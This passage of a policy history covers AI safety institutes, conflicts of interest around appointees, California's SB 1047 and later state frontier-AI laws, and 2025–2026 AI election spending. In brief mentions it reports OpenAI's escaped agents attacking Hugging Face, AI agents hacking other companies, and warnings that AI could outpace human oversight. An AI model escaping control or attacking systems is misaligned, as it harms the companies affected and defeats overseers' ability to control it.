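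### Paul Christiano and the standards agency

The American institute belonged to NIST, a federal agency that writes measurement standards and prides itself on neutrality. That neutrality came into question before the institute had a director. In December 2023, the leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about its plans to pay outside groups for AI safety research. According to VentureBeat, the concern was a possible partnership with RAND, which Open Philanthropy was then funding.

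The committee's leaders complained that NIST had not announced any competition for the money, and that AI safety researchers too often cited one another without exposing their work to outside experts. The first complaint is stronger, since a public agency should explain how it chooses grantees, whoever they are. The second was a fair criticism of some of the field, but it was also a reason for NIST to get involved, because an agency that specialises in measurement could have improved the research.

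In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over a plan to appoint Christiano. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, called it a "mutiny". According to VentureBeat's unnamed sources, staff feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the agency's objectivity, and complained that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was rushing the appointment through. Raimondo made him the institute's head of AI safety in April. No one is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment, and it is hard to tell from anonymous complaints how many people objected.

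Christiano was well qualified. At OpenAI he had helped develop the standard method for training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, when almost nobody outside the companies was doing such tests. But he had also advised Open Philanthropy, and he was an Anthropic trustee until he took the government job. Seven months later the institute published its test of Anthropic's model. It is not publicly known whether he worked on the test.

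Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, had said in a 2023 podcast that the chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be about even. The institute's first major draft guidance, in July 2024, was about people misusing AI to develop biological weapons, attack computer systems or produce child sexual abuse material. Its focus on misuse rather than on AI escaping human control suggests that views like his had not taken over the institute. Biden's executive order had already told NIST to write guidance on models that could be misused in such ways, so the agency would have published something like it under almost any head of safety.

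Raimondo also appointed people with quite different interests. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who became a senior adviser, is best known for a book arguing that big philanthropy can undermine democracy, so his appointment is evidence against a takeover by donors.

### Social scientists in the consortium

NIST invited companies, universities and campaign groups to join a consortium that would advise the institute. By December 2024 the consortium had more than 280 members. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025) uses it as one of two case studies of how research from the humanities and social sciences gets into AI policy.

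Such researchers study the social conditions that decide whom an AI system helps or harms. Oduro and colleagues conclude that getting this research into policy depends on building relationships and navigating the "uneven terrain" where academics, officials and practitioners meet. They think the common advice to "translate" findings into simpler language for officials does not address the main difficulty. They also note that the government already has ways to bring researchers into policymaking that academics may not know about.

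If the study is right, a place in a consortium of 280 organisations was worth little on its own. AI safety researchers had an advantage regardless of the quality of their arguments, because donor-funded fellowships and think tanks had already introduced many of them to officials. But the study is limited as evidence of unequal treatment. Three of its four authors work at Data & Society, an institute that does this kind of research, and two case studies of social scientists can't show whether engineers in the same consortium felt more useful.

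### New names in 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a team on criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

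Critics on the left, who had wanted the institute to pay more attention to discrimination, disliked the change. The Register, a technology news site, joked that Britons could enjoy their "biased, racist AI" so long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of AI, which it considers dangerous because the models are easy to attack.

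In June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and presented it as a partner for industry. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left. The centre would still test models by agreement, concentrating on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess Chinese models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

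### Which decisions reflected the appointees' views?

The two name changes are a rough test of the appointees' influence. Work that survived under ministers who disliked talk of AI doom probably had other supporters. Both countries kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and hacking, which intelligence agencies and the military would have wanted even without the effective altruism movement. Access to unreleased models did not depend on the appointees either, since the companies had promised it to the British taskforce by the time Hogarth's appointment became public.

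The British institute has worked on loss of control from the start and has paid for research on alignment. Few security officials were asking in 2023 whether a model might deceive its developers, so a government that had recruited only from GCHQ and the universities would probably have come to the subject later and with less money. The work continued after the institute was renamed, and in October 2025 the government's answer in the Lords still listed risks from autonomous systems among the institute's concerns.

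This research became politically important in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors warned that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read their main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

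Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office.

The evidence here is more direct than in any other case so far, because a prime minister quoted the advice when he announced his response. But Burnham had other reasons to act. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack that he thought AI had assisted had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for a package that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools and hospitals.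 So far he has announced plans, and the institute still has no power to demand a model.

The letter's authorship also complicates the idea that the movement captured the institute. Henry de Zoete was a Conservative political adviser and then an entrepreneur before he advised Sunak on AI. He did not come up through AI safety groups, but he now gives the prime minister much the same warning as they do. He probably learned it both from the researchers around him and from watching what the models could do.

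### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford later wrote the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI in 2025. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would be its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July. They assessed it under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires board members to declare private interests that might conflict with their public duties. They decided he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The department's top official agreed to these terms in August, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026).

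The arrangement lasted less than a week after it became public. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, and Onwurah asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford decided to resign two days later.

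*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that MPs had forced Clifford out. Clifford said that nobody had asked him to go and that he did not want his new job to become a distraction. Onwurah was not satisfied and said that "questions remain", according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

He agreed to stay as interim chair until 6 November, under stricter rules. Until then, ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald expressed confidence in these safeguards but also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. Officials had considered whether they could manage the conflict, but gave too little thought to whether people would believe they could.

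Darling (2026) argues in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that the damage is wider. Clifford was supposed to champion British AI companies, which must now compete with a lobbyist who has "the mobile phone number of every single senior politician and official who matters". Anthropic also bought at least four start-ups in 2026, so confidential knowledge of British research could be valuable to it.

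The rules on jobs after public office are more relevant here than recusal at ARIA, which does nothing about this. British ministers, senior civil servants and political advisers must seek advice or approval before taking a job within two years of leaving, and the conditions usually include a temporary ban on lobbying. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 on terms like these, and his lobbying ban ended in July 2026, two years after he left office. The code for members of public boards mostly leaves such matters to each body's own rules.

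American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company on a specific matter they handled in government, and bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. They may still work for the company and advise their new colleagues in private. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute, and Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, joined OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic (2025) also announced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior defence, intelligence and energy officials.

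Few of these people had any known connection to effective altruism. Anthropic wanted former senators for the same reasons arms manufacturers do. The prime minister who founded the British institute, the organiser of his summit and the first director of the American institute have all worked for Anthropic, and ordinary corporate lobbying explains this better than shared beliefs about the far future. Those beliefs may still have made Anthropic seem a more respectable place to work than its rivals.

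### Expertise and independence

*Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in government, makes the general case for appointments like Christiano's. Governments need technical experts to set priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce them. An official who has never tested a model would find it hard to judge whether a company's safety report was thorough. In 2023 the main alternative to hiring from safety groups and AI companies was to wait several years while universities trained other people.

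This was a good reason to hire them in 2023, but it gets weaker every year because hundreds of people have since learned to test models, some of them at the institutes. A government can now be more selective about shareholdings, previous employers and the range of opinion on its staff.

The independence problem also has two parts, financial interests and shared beliefs, and the rules deal only with the first. Hogarth's divestment shows that a government can remove a financial interest thoroughly if it tries. Shared beliefs need a different remedy, because experts cannot divest themselves of beliefs, and an expert with no opinions about AI would be of little use. The best protection is to let outsiders examine and dispute the evidence, which requires the institutes to publish their methods and results, including results that embarrass companies.

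An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to stay friendly with them and to employ people they like. Compulsory testing would weaken both incentives, because the institute could annoy companies without losing access to their models. It would also give the institute much more power, so the opinions of its staff would matter more than they do now, and Parliament would need to watch it closely.

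Parliament has had difficulty questioning the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. Its successor, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finally questioned the institute in public on 13 October, after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns and from representatives of four AI companies, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

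## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

British and American officials could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have placed legal duties on the developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws on the same subject.

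If AI safety groups serve the AI companies, as some critics think, the two should want much the same rules. SB 1047 is a good test of that claim because nearly everyone involved put their position in writing.

### Who wrote the bill

Wiener got the idea for the bill after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. That year he announced his intention to legislate and asked outside groups to help with the details. The blog's own account of the campaign comes from anonymous supporters of the bill.

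One of them was the Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the centre set up a separate body, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that it was set up partly because of enquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Pirate Wires concluded that the fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Both accounts could be true, since a senator can have the final say over a bill that someone else mostly drafted.

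The bill's two other sponsors had different interests. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Encode Justice organised young people against harms from AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, helped add stronger whistleblower protection after AI company staff complained that non-disclosure agreements silenced them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, thought this protection would have prevented or exposed an unapproved release of an OpenAI model in India, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Tasha McCauley later described under oath what was apparently the same episode.

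### What the bill would have required

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used about ten times as much computing power as any other model at the time. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the bill's duties as of June.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that described the tests the developer would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or, for some kinds of attack, at least $500 million in damage. The bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. Companies that rented out very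 large computing clusters had to check who their customers were.

A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen this. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

The committee pointed out that the risk assessments broadly matched what the companies already claimed to do. The main change was that the state could have punished a company for doing them badly.

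### What the companies wanted

The table below draws on letters from Anthropic (2024), Andreessen Horowitz (2024) and OpenAI (2024), and on an interview with Andreessen Horowitz partner Midha (2024) in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. The Markup quotes the letters from Meta and Google, and Fortune (2024) quotes Elon Musk's post.

| Company or person | Date in 2024 | Position | Main reason given |
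|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | June | Against | It would deter innovation and the open release of models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | 19 June, 2 August | Against | It would burden start-ups, and the law should punish misuse instead |
| Anthropic | 23 July | Against, unless amended | Nobody yet knows which precautions work best |
| Google | By 12 August | Against | It would drive AI development out of California |
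| OpenAI | 21 August | Against | Rules for frontier AI should be federal |
| Anthropic | 21 August | Cautiously for, after amendments | The benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | 26 August | For | "Risk to the public" |

The safety groups and most of the large companies were therefore on opposite sides. Even Anthropic, which had the closest ties to effective altruism, began by asking the legislature to remove much of what the Action Fund supported. Musk's xAI would have had to obey the law if it built a large enough model, so he was supporting a bill that could have worked against his own interests. Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, was also a safety adviser to xAI, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that he deserves much of the credit for Musk's post.

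Some of the companies' staff disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on a September statement that called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, and xAI's head of legal.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about chemical and nuclear weapons. Most of its letter was about which government should regulate, and it did not argue that the required precautions were bad.

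### Should a developer answer for what others do with its model?

Midha compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer liable for an accident after the driver had modified the car. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse to help, and so in Anthropic's view owes some duty to try.

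Anthropic's argument works well for companies that keep their models on their own servers, but less well for open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The committee acknowledged this problem in its analysis. Under the June text, a developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else had retrained it with nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a covered model. But OpenAI had said that as few as 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), begin to change a model's behaviour. GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone else could therefore start to change a model trained on that much data by using one 65-millionth as many tokens, and the original developer might still be responsible for the result.

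SB 1047 was a bigger problem for Meta, which gives away its Llama models, than for Anthropic, which sells access to Claude. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which depend on open software, told Wiener that they supported his aims but feared the bill would harm open-source developers. A later version exempted people who spent less than $10 million on retraining a model, which helped start-ups but not the model's original developer.

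Academics were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it a "solid step forward". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley opposed it, and Stoica predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year. Li had founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Stoica had co-founded the AI company Databricks. These interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but the difficulty with retrained models exists regardless of who raised it.

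Andreessen Horowitz also made claims that the bill's text did not support. Midha said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The firm had a better case on criminal penalties. The bill required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and the firm argued that honest executives might reasonably fear prosecution over assessments that were bound to be partly guesswork.

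### Did Dan Hendrycks stand to profit?

On 2 July 2024 Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before a legislative committee. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly with tools for testing and securing AI models. Pirate Wires pointed out that the bill would require audits and safety plans, and that companies might buy Gray Swan's products to prepare for them.

Hendrycks answered that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. He added that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm does, in which the auditor asks "did you actually do the stuff you said you did". Pirate Wires replied that such an auditor would still need test results, and that Gray Swan sold a tool for producing them. This was a fair point. Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest, and legislators who heard him on 2 July may not have known about it.

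On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company added that it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares at about $20 million.

The Action Fund kept campaigning after this, and joined the other sponsors in deploring the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Money from Gray Swan therefore does not explain why Hendrycks and his centre wanted the law. The bill's opponents also had financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz, which told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, kept those investments.

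### What the amendments removed

In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee changed the bill substantially. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and left oversight to a Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It also removed the threat of perjury and reduced the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance".

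These changes matched much of what Anthropic had proposed in its July letter. Anthropic had argued that AI safety was too new a science for the state to prescribe precautions. Its own safety policy had taken its leaders months to write and was still ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans, with penalties for lying about them and liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

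In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original". The bill kept the audits, the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had asked to extend to 15 days. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company before it did any harm.

Most opponents did not change their minds. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition complained that the amendments failed to address "the vast majority" of the core concerns, listing liability first. In a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill also found "substantial problems" in the new version. The companies could accept safety plans, which many already had, but did not want a court to judge whether those plans were good enough.

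### Why Newsom vetoed it

SB 1047 passed its final votes by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted future rules to be based on better evidence.

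The supporters quoted by Astral Codex Ten did not believe Newsom's first reason for the veto, since no opponent had been asking for stricter rules on small models. They suspected that rich donors had influenced him, particularly the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Nobody has shown that Conway changed Newsom's mind. But exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers, which suggests that model size was not his decisive objection.

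In between, Newsom had asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar were two of its three leaders, and Cuéllar later became an Anthropic trustee and then an executive there. The group endorsed "trust but verify", and Wiener based SB 53 on its report.

### Three laws instead of one

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the deadline and fine given for New York.

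Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It largely copies the other two laws but adds annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) give the penalties, and Particle News gives the reporting deadline.

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 text) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
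|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Vetoed | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of developing the model | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Support from AI companies | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |

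For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the June 2024 text of SB 1047 allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum in any of the three laws. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its customer checks and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

The Illinois audits are narrow. Auditors will check whether a company has followed its own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Hendrycks described this accounting-style audit in 2024. It should catch a company that promises a test and then skips it, but a company that promises very little could pass easily.

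### Why the companies came round

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill's disclosure rules and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 included most of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including 15 days to report safety incidents. But in August 2024 Anthropic had also told Newsom that transparency alone was insufficient, because companies could announce very weak precautions and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It had said that stronger liability for catastrophes, or something equally forceful, was also needed. SB 53 contains neither, but Anthropic may have endorsed it simply because it preferred a modest law to none.

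OpenAI moved further, having opposed SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that states should leave frontier AI to Washington. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by signing similar federal or European agreements. The next year it praised Illinois for "a thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety", according to the website AnIntent. One explanation is that Congress had still passed no frontier AI law, and three similar state laws were less of a patchwork than OpenAI had feared. AnIntent offers a less flattering one, noting that OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm. A lawsuit after a disaster could ruin even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can easily afford an annual audit.

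Trade groups still opposed the Illinois audits in 2026, warning that auditors might expose sensitive systems, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not represent the views of the whole industry.

Safety advocates and the two companies have come to support some of the same laws, mostly because the advocates accepted much less than they first asked for. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. This has some value, since a company under pressure from competitors can quietly abandon a voluntary commitment.

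Their influence on state law is easier to trace than RAND's influence on Biden's executive order. The Action Fund helped to draft SB 1047, the veto of that bill led to the expert group and SB 53, and Illinois copied much of SB 53. The Illinois House passed its version unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so by then such a law could win votes without effective altruists' help. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Large developers are unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state, so the laws may in practice set a national minimum unless Congress overrides them. Parts of the industry have been spending heavily to get Congress to do so.

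## Election money and the campaign against effective altruism, 2025 to 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, blamed Anthropic for the wave of state AI bills. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing Anthropic of shaping regulation for its own benefit by scaring legislators into passing laws that would hurt start-ups.

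A month later, Sacks also tried to explain why Americans use AI a great deal but trust it very little. Roytburg (2025) reported that he blamed a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a shadowy network of rich effective altruists. Within a year, the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name.

### What Sacks got right

The network exists, and $1 billion is a believable sum because Coefficient Giving alone committed about a third of that to AI safety in 2025. Some of the movement's money also reaches journalists. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and other newsrooms. Tarbell's donors include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

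Sacks would also have to show that this spending caused the distrust, and people have plainer reasons for it, such as fear for their jobs and privacy. Amodei answered his charge against Anthropic by saying that the company wanted to exempt small developers. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to crush start-ups, though it could still favour Anthropic over its large rivals.

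The charge continued after Sacks left his official post. By April 2026, super PACs that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked to Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Anthropic replied that all AI companies, including itself, needed more scrutiny.

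### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, the company sued.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, blamed effective altruism for the dispute with Anthropic. In remarks that Forlini quotes, he called the movement's rhetoric "sanctimonious" and complained of an attempt to "strong arm the United States military into submission". But the dispute was really over a contract, and a civil liberties lawyer could have insisted on both of Anthropic's conditions without appealing to longtermism.

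Some officials put their complaints aside for a time, according to Curi and Caputo. Others remained hostile to Amodei himself. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

### September 2026

Calls to slow AI development had been growing since the summer. In June, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. On 9 July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on an essay that recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Its supporters wanted the last steps to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

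On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents. A week later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. AI agents hacked other companies too, and by mid-September Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower progress, as Amodei had.

Trump rejected this almost immediately. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). On social media he compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

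The X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The administration's stated worry was China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that an administration that treats technological primacy as a matter of national security can call any American slowdown dangerous. Forlini adds a second reason, the stock market, which had risen a great deal on AI shares. Neither reason requires an attack on a charitable movement. But Musk and Altman were giving the same warnings as effective altruists, and they were awkward targets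 for an administration that wanted American AI companies to win. Effective altruists were much easier to attack because most of them are on the left, many are vegan, and some want open borders.

The memo about Anthropic appeared the following week. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it and that it circulated in the White House. Their account suggests that it was advice on how to attack an opponent. The news agency AFP, whose account is less detailed, has called it a White House memo, which makes it sound official.

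The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and presented Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky as part of "the Anthropic knot". It also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly connect any of these to Dario Amodei.

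Most of this has some truth to it. GiveWell's charities mainly help foreigners, some effective altruists pay for shrimp welfare, and longtermists count future people. But the memo greatly exaggerated Amodei's role by placing him at the movement's foundation, when he was an early follower rather than a founder.

Amodei was back at the White House soon after the attack. On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo reported on the memo, Trump hosted a lunch there for the heads of the large technology companies. Amodei told reporters afterwards that "if we work with the President and everyone here, we can win safely".

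### Attempts to override state laws

The campaign against effective altruism began less than two months before the elections, when the AI industry had already been preparing for them for a year. The industry mainly wanted a single national law to replace the states' separate laws.

Congress had already refused more than once to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing them for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress to act.

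### Leading the Future and its opponents

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). It supports light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. It has a committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

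Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that official filings show $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna, for a total of $75 million. The figure announced at the launch may therefore have included promises. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, the investor who had lobbied against SB 1047, regretted having given anything, according to an aide.

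Public First campaigns for stronger rules on AI. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set it up. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action. Public First also has a committee for each party, called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values".

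Smaller groups on the same side appeared during 2026. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, which attacked Republicans over AI, announced $4 million in spending. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded another group, You Can Push Back. Anthropic is the best-known donor on this side, but Larsen's money is hardly evidence of an effective altruist network.

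AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed official filings and found that the super PAC Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way broke federal disclosure rules.

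### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's most important target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The super PAC spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, the most for any House primary that year.

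Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's $8.1 million therefore helped to elect another supporter of regulation. That made the race a poor example for deterring other politicians from writing AI laws, which may have been the group's aim. Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

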